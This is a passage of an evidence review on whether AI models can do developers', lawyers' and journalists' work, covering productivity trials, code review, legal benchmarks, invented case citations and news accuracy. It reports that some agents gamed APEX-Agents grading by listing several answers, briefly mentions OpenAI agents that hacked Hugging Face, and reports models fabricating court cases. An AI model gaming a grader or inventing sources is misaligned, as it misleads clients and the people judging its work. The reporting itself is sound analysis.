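- The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

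Human reviewers still approved about half of the pull requests without comment, and they may have read every line or barely looked.

*The End of Code Review* argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. This company had gone some way towards that without obvious damage, as developers didn't revert (undo) merged changes more often than before. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because somebody has to notice a problem before anyone reverts the change. If fewer people read the code, some faults may stay hidden for longer.

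*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Evidence on upkeep is older, but more favorable to agents than many critics expected. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and humans in public projects from December 2024 to July 2025, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. In that time, 11.5% of the human changes were reverted, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ reliably from the human rate. None of the five agents' code needed more follow-up work per changed line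 than human code did.

This doesn't prove that Codex is a more careful programmer than a person. Users choose which work to give an agent, and may keep the risky changes for themselves. Kraishan identified reverts by searching the later history of the file that each change had altered most, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change to that file. Ninety days is also too short to reveal a poor design that makes every later change a little harder.

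Developers who use AI also have more difficulty with old code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI was associated with a 44% rise in a developer's pull requests in repositories created since 2022. (A repository holds a project's code and its history.) In older repositories the rise was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. But many developers spend their careers on systems built before 2022, and agents are likely to change their work more slowly than these headline figures suggest.

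When software fails, an agent can read the error messages, find the cause and propose a fix, perhaps faster than anyone on the team, but it can't take responsibility for the damage. If a billing system charges customers twice, the company has to refund them, explain what happened and decide whether to switch the system off in the meantime. That is easier if someone understands the system. He et al. cite research suggesting that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of their own software, so a team could still be responsible for a failure but know less of what it needs to deal with it.

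### Are developers actually faster?

METR's first controlled trial is still one of the most quoted pieces of evidence on AI coding, although it tested an earlier generation of tools. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys.

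METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results point towards a speedup, but neither rules out a slowdown.

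The second trial probably missed the work on which AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said it would be painful to spend 20 hours on something AI could finish in two. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

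Time had also become hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speedup was likely larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, because those are the tasks that developers were most likely to withhold from the experiment.

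METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to speed up the same script for training an AI model. Those who happened to get Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. But it suggests that results from early 2026 are already out of date for tasks like this one.

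Studies inside companies cover much more work, but nobody assigned the tools at random. At the company with the doubling target, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed over that period, so He et al. compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

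The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours were not the main explanation either. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but productive people may have used the tools more.

It is less clear how much of this extra code reaches customers. At the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied, adopting agents increased the amount of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed pieces of work, such as a feature or bug fix that is now in use, and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no significant change in employment.

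Both results can be right. He et al. studied a company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, and they counted changes to its code. Chen and Stratton averaged over firms in which some developers barely used the tools, and counted finished work. If review or testing is the bottleneck, developers can produce far more code while customers get new features at nearly the same rate. Both datasets end in spring 2026, so they can't show what the current models do.

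Anthropic reports a larger change, with its contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that the multiple was 2.5 in late 2025 and 5.8 in early 2026. Kwa thinks AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, and that people now write very little of it by hand.

A share close to 100% means that AI typed nearly all the code, but people may still have decided what to build. Kwa tried to estimate how much a researcher's output rises when they produce eight times as much code. In the simplest version of the calculation, output is *code*^β × *other work*^(1−β), where β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, about 2.8.

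The answer also depends on why there are extra lines. AI may use more lines for the same function, or people may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write themselves. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's rough figure from METR's first trial, the same formula gives about 2.1. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, although others at METR disagree.

In April, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

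Outsiders can see such work directly in OpenAI's public repository for Codex. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced changes that would take such a developer more than 24 hours in total, by these estimates.

Other organisations know much less about the value of their AI-generated code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes one where the volume of such code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. An employee there admitted having no way to put a monetary value on those lines.

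### Could a company do without its developers?

MirrorCode is the best reason for employers to think that models can do developers' work. If $251 buys at least two weeks of programming, few companies will want to pay a person $4,000 for the same work. Time horizons are growing, and Fable 5.2 costs less to use than Fable 5.1. As with the ten lawyers, a company could also need fewer developers even if agents don't do any one developer's whole job, unless the company wants more software.

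Spending on models has sometimes risen even as prices fell. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. That works out at roughly $20 per pull request, not counting the time people spent reviewing. But $856 is still a small part of a developer's monthly salary, so the cost of running agents is unlikely to save many jobs.

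Unclear requirements are a much better reason to doubt that models can replace developers. In MirrorCode, the agent can settle any question about what to build by checking the original program. A company that wants something new has no such program to copy. Suppose it asks an agent to add a late fee to overdue invoices. The agent needs to know whether the fee applies to customers who have paid half, are disputing the bill, or have contracts that forbid late fees. A good agent will ask, but somebody at the company has to know the answers.

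That person doesn't have to be a developer. A finance manager probably knows more about disputed bills than the programmers do, and could answer an agent's questions directly. For a small new program whose failure would do little harm, that may already make a developer unnecessary. Going without one is much riskier in a fifteen-year-old billing system, where adding the fee could change the tax calculation in a part of the program the finance manager has never heard of. The manager wouldn't know to ask about it, and the agent's tests might not cover it.

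Agents may learn to catch more of these problems themselves, and Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode suggests they already catch some. Developers would then have less reviewing to do, because they would send back fewer bad changes. If that happens, the number of finished features and working systems should grow faster; so far it has grown much less than the amount of code.

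## Can they do the work of lawyers?

Mistakes in legal work are harder to catch than mistakes in software, whether a person or a model makes them, because nobody can test a contract the way a coding agent can test its own code. A badly worded clause may do no harm for years, until the two sides have a dispute and somebody reads it closely.

Legal research and writing, the kind of work models do best, also take up only about 28% of lawyers' working time, according to a survey of 92 lawyers that Mercor ran before it built *APEX-Agents*. On average, the lawyers counted half of their time as core legal work. Research took a quarter of that half, and writing memos, contracts and other documents took nearly a third. Most of the other half went on meetings, messages, administration and learning.

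### Research, document review and drafting

Legal research means finding the statutes and past decisions that answer a question. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI gave the same 200 research questions to practising lawyers and to four AI products. According to Scott on the website Legal Cheek, graders judged whether each answer was correct, cited valid sources and was clear enough to send to a client. All four products beat the lawyers. ChatGPT was the only one not built for law, but LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, reports that all the products' scores were within four points of each other.

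The lawyers had to work without generative AI, and some important vendors did not take part, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The products struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions, and the lawyers did better when answers needed more nuance. But the test is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. A model can probably write a memo on a settled point of law in one state at least as well as the average associate.

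Vals AI had already tested several products on other legal tasks in February 2025. The lawyers in that test didn't know they were taking part, because their assignments looked like ordinary client requests (LawNext, 2025). One product, Oliver, beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them.

The best evidence on document review comes from a court. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the judge to rule in their favor by default. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 of these requests a year in debt cases, spending about four minutes on each and checking more than a dozen requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 judgments the court had granted. They found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced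 the amount in 10%, and that 32% contained errors the plaintiff should have corrected first.

The team then built an assistant that recommends a decision on each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The students had more time than court staff do, so the tool might help more in a real courthouse. A person still made every decision, so the assistant supported the students' work rather than replacing them. But a model that is less capable than a careful lawyer can still be useful when the lawyer would have only four minutes.

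Three trials of drafting and similar work show how quickly the tools have improved:

- Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave some law students GPT-4. Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their work rose only slightly and unevenly.
- For *AI-Powered Lawyering*, published in 2025, 127 students did six assignments each. Michigan Law (2025) explains that every student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers. AI improved quality on four of the six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them.
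- In a 2026 trial with about 100 students, AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

The three trials used different assignments and grading, so their results don't form a single trend. All three also tested students, who may gain more from AI than a lawyer with twenty years of experience would. And because the students worked with AI, the trials show little about what the model would have produced alone.

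### Negotiation, advice and advocacy

Models are noticeably worse at negotiating, largely because they are too agreeable. RedlineBench, which micro1 built with the legal company Crosby, simulates three deals between a small software company and much larger customers. The two sides take turns marking up a contract, and practising lawyers wrote the reference answers and grading criteria. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 50.5%.

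The models met 80% to 99% of the criteria where the lawyers had accepted a change by the other side, but only 6% to 50% where the lawyers had pushed back. They scored highest on helping to close the deal, which was easy because they agreed to nearly everything.

The models did worst in the opening round, when they had to decide for themselves which clauses to contest. GPT-5.5 scored 30.3% there and more than 55% in each later round. The lawyers agreed most about the opening round, so the low score is hard to explain as a matter of taste. Newer models don't seem to have improved much. Grok 4.7 leads the RedlineBench ranking in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 49.5%, though Mercor's set-up may differ from micro1's. Neither company reports how a lawyer would score on another lawyer's criteria, but that score would probably also be well below 100%.

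The evidence on advice is more favourable to AI, but it comes from classrooms. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between answers to students' questions about contract law. They preferred the AI's answer to a fellow professor's 75% of the time. They also flagged AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often, in 3.5% of cases according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The AI answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Google research tool, both long out of date.

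Clients' questions, unlike most students' questions, often leave out facts needed to answer them. The lawyer with the supply agreement, for instance, learned only by phone that the client was short of cash. A good model might ask the right question too, but a test of 40 written questions can't show whether it would.

Most of what researchers know about advocacy comes from asking lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work in public defence, representing defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The interviewees saw the most promise in sifting evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy. People may overestimate how special the most prestigious part of their own job is, but a defence lawyer has to win the trust of a frightened client and react to a witness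 within seconds, and no document benchmark tests either ability.

### Completing a whole assignment

APEX-Agents tries to reproduce the messiness of real work, in which a lawyer rarely gets a clear question with the relevant pages attached. Teams of professionals took roles such as partner or associate and spent five to ten days on a fictional project, while one of them played the client. Mercor turned their emails, spreadsheets and drafts into 33 simulated workplaces. Corporate lawyers, investment bankers and consultants then wrote tasks that an AI agent can complete from the files, each with a short list of criteria that a correct answer must meet. The agent gets the request, the files and ordinary office software, but no web access. Another AI model checks its answer against each criterion.

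Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* gives an example task about an accident at sea. The agent has to work out the maximum liability of two companies under the US Oil Pollution Act and write a memo saying which is liable for more. It needs three sources, including a survey of the ship. To pass, the memo must give the right figure for each company ($56,709,300 for the first) and conclude that the two are equal. These are the only three criteria, so the quality of the argument and writing doesn't affect the result.

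In January 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of all tasks and 25.9% of the lawyers' tasks. In September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed GPT-6 Astra at 67.9% on the lawyers' tasks. The two scores on the lawyers' tasks may not be comparable. The January score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion. The September leaderboard's figures are unlabeled, and the stated main basis for its ranking is a more generous measure, the average share of criteria met. By that measure, the best agent in January already scored 39.5% across all three jobs.

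The 67.9% is probably a strict score all the same. Mercor's page on lawyer agents gives GPT-6 Astra both scores, and the strict one is much closer:

| Lawyers' tasks | Met every criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 | 25.9% | not given for lawyers' tasks alone |
| GPT-6 Astra, later in 2026 | 73.4% | 88.9% |

The strict score nearly tripled within the year, but some of that gain may have little to do with legal ability. Mercor changed the software around the agents, and it had published the tasks with model answers in January, so developers could have trained on them. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents that gamed the grading by giving several answers where only one was right. The judge looked only for the right answer, so the extra ones did not lower the score. Such a response would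 be less useful to a client who asked what an accident could cost and was told either $20 million or $57 million.

The revised version has 240 tasks and gives no credit for such answers. It also describes the tasks more clearly, which tends to raise scores, so its results aren't strictly comparable with January's. Gemini 4 Carbon now has the top score, 84.2% across the three jobs. Models are less consistent than this score suggests. In September, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, yet it passed only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

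Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, published a much stricter test in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks with about 60 criteria each. In one, a partner asks for a memo on the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The agent has to find every contract that gives the other party special rights if the company changes ownership, rate the risks and recommend what to do. It fails the task if the memo misses any of 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues.

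At first, almost every attempt failed. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 7.1%, at about $51 and 22 minutes per task. Fable 5 later scored 14.2% on Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark. On Vals AI's version, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026, updated 19 November), Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1%, at about $11 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3% and Fable 5.2 only 5.0%. The three versions differ, so the rise from 7% to 27% is only a rough guide to progress.

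Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on the revised APEX-Agents but failed nearly three quarters of Harvey's tasks. The number of criteria per task could explain most of the difference. The model met 96.3% of the individual criteria on Harvey's test. If it had a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all four in a typical APEX-Agents task 86% of the time, but all 60 in a Harvey task only 10% of the time. Its actual pass rate on Harvey's test is higher than 10%, probably because its mistakes are concentrated in the harder tasks.

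Harvey defends its all-or-nothing rule by arguing that a memo that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since either of the missing two could sink the deal. That is right if the memo goes straight to the client, but in most firms a partner reads it first. An associate's first draft probably misses things too, but Harvey's results include no score for human associates. Grading errors might also prevent a perfect memo from getting full marks. If an AI judge wrongly failed one criterion in a hundred, 45% of perfect 60-criterion memos would fail.

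Harvey also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a product that combines several models, and it concluded from the results that no single model is enough for legal work. LawNext (2026) points out that the benchmark reflects a vendor's choices about what legal work is. But Harvey published the tasks, and outside groups have run the test, so readers don't have to rely on Harvey alone for the scores.

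So the best model's memo misses about two of sixty points on average. Such a draft is cheap and very useful to a lawyer who can find the missing points, but a client without a lawyer may never learn that they are missing.

### Cases that don't exist

The most embarrassing mistakes are invented court decisions. A language model produces likely text, and a case citation is easy to imitate because it is just two names, a few numbers and a year. When a model has no real case to cite in support of an argument, it may make one up. If the person filing the document doesn't look the case up, the fake reaches the court, where the judge or the other side tries to find it and can't.

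In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of them involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

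Lawyers too still get caught citing cases that AI made up. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister in London relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

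Training and office policies don't always help. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer filed a document with invented quotations from real cases and, after learning of the problem, removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

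It is hard to tell whether newer models make such mistakes less often. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they find real decisions first and have the model write from those, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. In the trial with 127 students, Vincent AI made up less than o1-preview and even less than the students themselves, according to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), but that report comes from vLex, which makes Vincent AI.

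The court records can't settle the question either. They include only the cases that a judge noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. That number has surely grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The error rate could therefore have fallen while the number of recorded cases kept rising. The recorded cases are also few compared with the 15 million civil suits that Americans file in state courts every year.

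Software can easily check whether a case exists, so invented cases should become less common. The kind of error in Brinsa's example is harder to prevent, because the cases were real and somebody had to read them to see that they didn't say what the lawyer claimed.

### What a client needs a licensed lawyer for

Courts can punish lawyers for these mistakes because lawyers are personally responsible for what they file. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have a basis in law. A judge can fine a lawyer who signs carelessly, and the profession can take away their licence, but neither can do much to punish a model.

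A lawyer also owes the client competent work, confidentiality and freedom from conflicts of interest, and the client can sue if the lawyer falls short. Under legal privilege, the other side generally can't demand to see what a client told a lawyer to get legal advice, so the client can speak frankly. The privilege belongs to the client but normally covers only conversations with a lawyer, so someone who confides in a chatbot may have no such protection. With few exceptions, only a licensed lawyer may speak for another person in court.

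These rules protect the profession better than they protect individual lawyers' jobs. A filing needs one lawyer's signature, however many associates used to work on it. As with the ten lawyers, if a model takes over part of the work, some of those associates could still lose their jobs without anyone breaking a rule.

The rules can also change. Most US states allow only lawyers to own law firms, which makes it hard for a technology company to become one. Arizona has dropped that rule, and England and Wales allow outside owners. States could also let approved AI systems handle simple matters such as uncontested debts, perhaps with compulsory insurance in place of a lawyer's personal liability. Lawyers strongly influence these rules and have an interest in keeping them, so change may well be slow.

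Clients can also avoid the rules legally. A company may review its own supply agreement without hiring anyone, and much of a commercial lawyer's work is of this kind. Whether the company should do so depends on how much it would lose by missing two points out of sixty. The risk is probably worth taking for a $5,000 order, but for the $458 million purchase, legal fees are a small price for having a lawyer check the contract too.

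Many people have no lawyer for a model to replace. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that roughly three quarters of US civil cases involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. If a model helps a defendant write a response, it does work that no lawyer would have done. It may also create work for the lawyer on the other side, who can no longer win by default. But people without legal training are also the least able to notice a bad argument or a fake case, as Charlotin's database shows.

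### Training the lawyers who check the work

A partner can check a model's memo only because they spent years doing similar work as a junior. In *From up or out to up and out* (2026), an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe large firms as pyramids. Many juniors do high-volume work, such as contract review and first-pass research, and the money they bring in supports fewer partners above them. Roberts and Wilkins warn that automating this work threatens the training of future partners. They expect the remaining lawyers to move towards work that requires more judgment, but admit that this may be "what every disrupted profession tells itself".

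The worry is reasonable. A lawyer who has read fifty supply agreements will notice an odd clause in the next one, and lawyers need that skill to find what a model has missed. They are unlikely to learn it as well from reading fifty summaries.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who worked on all three drafting trials, is more optimistic. In the 2026 trial, students first pulled together legal materials, then applied the rules and revised their analysis. Those who had AI at the start did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Schwarcz thinks AI helped them understand the legal framework, and that using it well "can also make you a better lawyer". The researchers were more worried about students who used AI to revise their work.

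This is good evidence that AI needn't make students stop thinking, but an experiment with a few exercises can't show what happens over the eight or ten years it takes to become a partner. Firms could protect juniors' training by having them review some contracts by hand and then compare their notes with the model's. But clients may refuse to pay for those hours, and a rival that skipped the expense could hire the juniors once they were good.

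## Can they do the work of journalists?

Reporters have to find out what is true and write about it, and models are much better at the writing. Models can also help find things out, but mainly when somebody has already written the facts down. Reporters often start without any existing material like that which lawyers and developers often work from, such as a contract or a faulty program.

Suppose a town council votes to close its swimming pool, and a councillor's brother hopes to build flats on the site. A model can write a decent 400-word report from the minutes in seconds, but the brother's plans won't be in the minutes. To uncover them, somebody has to hear a rumour, interview reluctant sources and find a record that proves it. General benchmarks such as GDPval measure little of this part of the job.

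### Working from material that already exists

Newspapers already use models to summarise and rewrite articles. In 2026, McClatchy, which owns 30 US newspapers, introduced a tool it calls a "Content Scaling Agent". *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the papers have mainly used it to summarise their own reporters' articles. The Media Copilot, a trade site, lets an AI draft some of its posts from other outlets' work. For instance, an AI drafted and an editor revised *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarises a column by Emma Roth in The Verge.

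Both uses depend on a person having done the reporting first. They can also go wrong after the model has finished. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes involving AI, reports that The New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The summary may have been fair, but it was wrong to present it as his words.

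Language is no longer much of an obstacle for chatbots, but finding good sources in each language still is. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on questions about new BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but only 79% of their answers in Hindi were correct, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources gave different details.

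In September 2026, McClatchy laid off the only Spanish-speaking reporter at the Tri-City Herald in Washington state. A model could translate the paper's stories into Spanish, but residents who speak only Spanish no longer have a reporter there they can call.

Models help most when there is far too much material for people to read. In January 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of PDFs concerning the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. At one minute a page, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that The New York Times used to search them. A reporter typed a question, and the agent turned it into database queries and searched the files, the newspaper's archive and other outlets' headlines. It returned an answer with citations that the reporter could check.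 It also matched duplicate documents, which helped reporters see which material was new.

More than 100 journalists used the agent, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories. This is a strong case for using agents to supplement journalists' work, since no newsroom would have paid people to read all those pages. Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Times, argue that newsrooms should use agents to search source material rather than as "autonomous writers".

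Other developers want agents to write the whole article. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) presents Data2Story, a system that turns a dataset into an illustrated story, and compares the results with published pieces from outlets such as The Economist. Its developers also recommend it as a partner for journalists rather than a replacement. Each comparison starts with a dataset that a person has already found and considered interesting, and finding such a dataset is often the hard part of data journalism.

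### Finding out what nobody has published

A model can prepare an interview, send questions to a press office and hold a conversation by text or voice. That may be enough to ask a museum about its new opening hours. There seems to be no good test of whether a model can get a reluctant person to reveal something, notice an evasive answer and return to it ten minutes later.

Cultivating a source is harder still, because the source may have something to lose. An official who could be fired for talking wants to know who will see the messages and whether the reporter would go to court to protect their identity. A model can write a reassuring reply, but it can't go to court, and the official may reasonably wonder what records its operator keeps.

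Witnessing an event requires someone to be there, or at least a camera or a transcript. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes how RuntimeWire, a small American site, used a transcript to report details of the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI revealed the details at a security conference in Las Vegas in 2026. RuntimeWire had nobody there, but it published three hours before the technology magazine Wired.

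The site's founder, Ryan Merket, spotted the disclosure in a live transcript and decided that it was news. His agents compared it with official material and earlier records of the incident, and the first version of the story went online about six minutes after he gave them the transcript. Reporters who make a living from being first with public announcements should probably worry about this. But a person noticed the disclosure, and the agents would have had no transcript to work from if OpenAI had not chosen to make the information public.

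Models can do a good deal of verification, at least on the public web. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) tested four ways of organising agents, all with the same model, on 50 tasks, from checking a single claim to tracing conflicts of interest. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%. Every version exceeded 85% on the simple fact checks, but scores on the investigative tasks ranged from 64% to 78%. The best version divided the work among a researcher, a writer and an editor, but its overall lead could be due to chance.

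The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, so current models would probably do better. But Kraishan and colleagues graded the answers automatically, by comparing their wording and key facts with a reference. An agent that found every real conflict of interest and added an imaginary one might still get a good mark, while a newspaper that printed the same list could face a libel suit. The agents finished in 30 to 60 seconds on average, whereas real investigations can take months because reporters have to wait for records and persuade people to talk.

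Verification also includes judging sources. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals define standards for AI answers about politics, then trained AI judges to apply them. One judge sorted sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagged media under state control. It scored 0.81 for the types and 0.97 for state control on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A model can therefore apply a written policy on sources fairly reliably.

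But NewsBench's rule for facts is more lenient than a newsroom's. Its experts marked a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true otherwise, even when the evidence was ambiguous. That is sensible for grading chatbots, since graders can't investigate every claim. A new, unsupported rumour about the councillor's brother would count as true under this rule, though, because nobody would have published anything to contradict it. An editor would want evidence before printing it.

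### When people ask a chatbot for the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the best-known study of AI accuracy on news, tested what the public gets from an AI assistant with no journalist in between. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked on it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. They asked four assistants 30 common questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, meaning opinions that the assistant added and attributed to the broadcaster.

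Reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. The assistants cited pages that didn't support their claims, or gave no source. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and missing context 14%. In one answer, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment to report that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

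| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's poor sourcing raised the total considerably, and the other three assistants averaged about 34%. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for an audience, and they didn't grade human news stories by the same criteria. A short radio bulletin with no links or background might do badly on those criteria too.

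The test is also old, since the broadcasters used the free versions from May and June 2025. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC test published that February. No one seems to have repeated the test with the same questions and grading. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

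The closest newer test, by Suzgun and colleagues from February 2026, used 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly, although it had also written the questions, which may have helped it a little. When the researchers removed the answer options on one day in April, average accuracy fell by 16% to 17%. So chatbots have become good at finding a specific fact in the news. But a multiple-choice test barely measures the sourcing and context problems that the broadcasters reported, so this doesn't show that chatbots have fixed them.

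The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small mistake, as readers' questions often do. Models that answered 88% to 96% of normal questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of these right. The highest rate for any model of accepting the invented fact was 64%. A journalist who used such a model to check a tip could get a confident answer based on the tipster's mistake.

Chatbots do better against well-known falsehoods. In a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, six chatbots challenged foreign propaganda more often than four search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One of the 30 questions was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. A likely reason for the difference is that reporters and fact-checkers had already published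 corrections that the chatbots could find.

More than 70% of the errors on the BBC questions occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right article. Once a chatbot had the article, it nearly always answered correctly. Without web search, accuracy fell by 31% to 46%. The high scores therefore depended on BBC journalists having found out the facts a few hours earlier.

### How much published news is AI-written?

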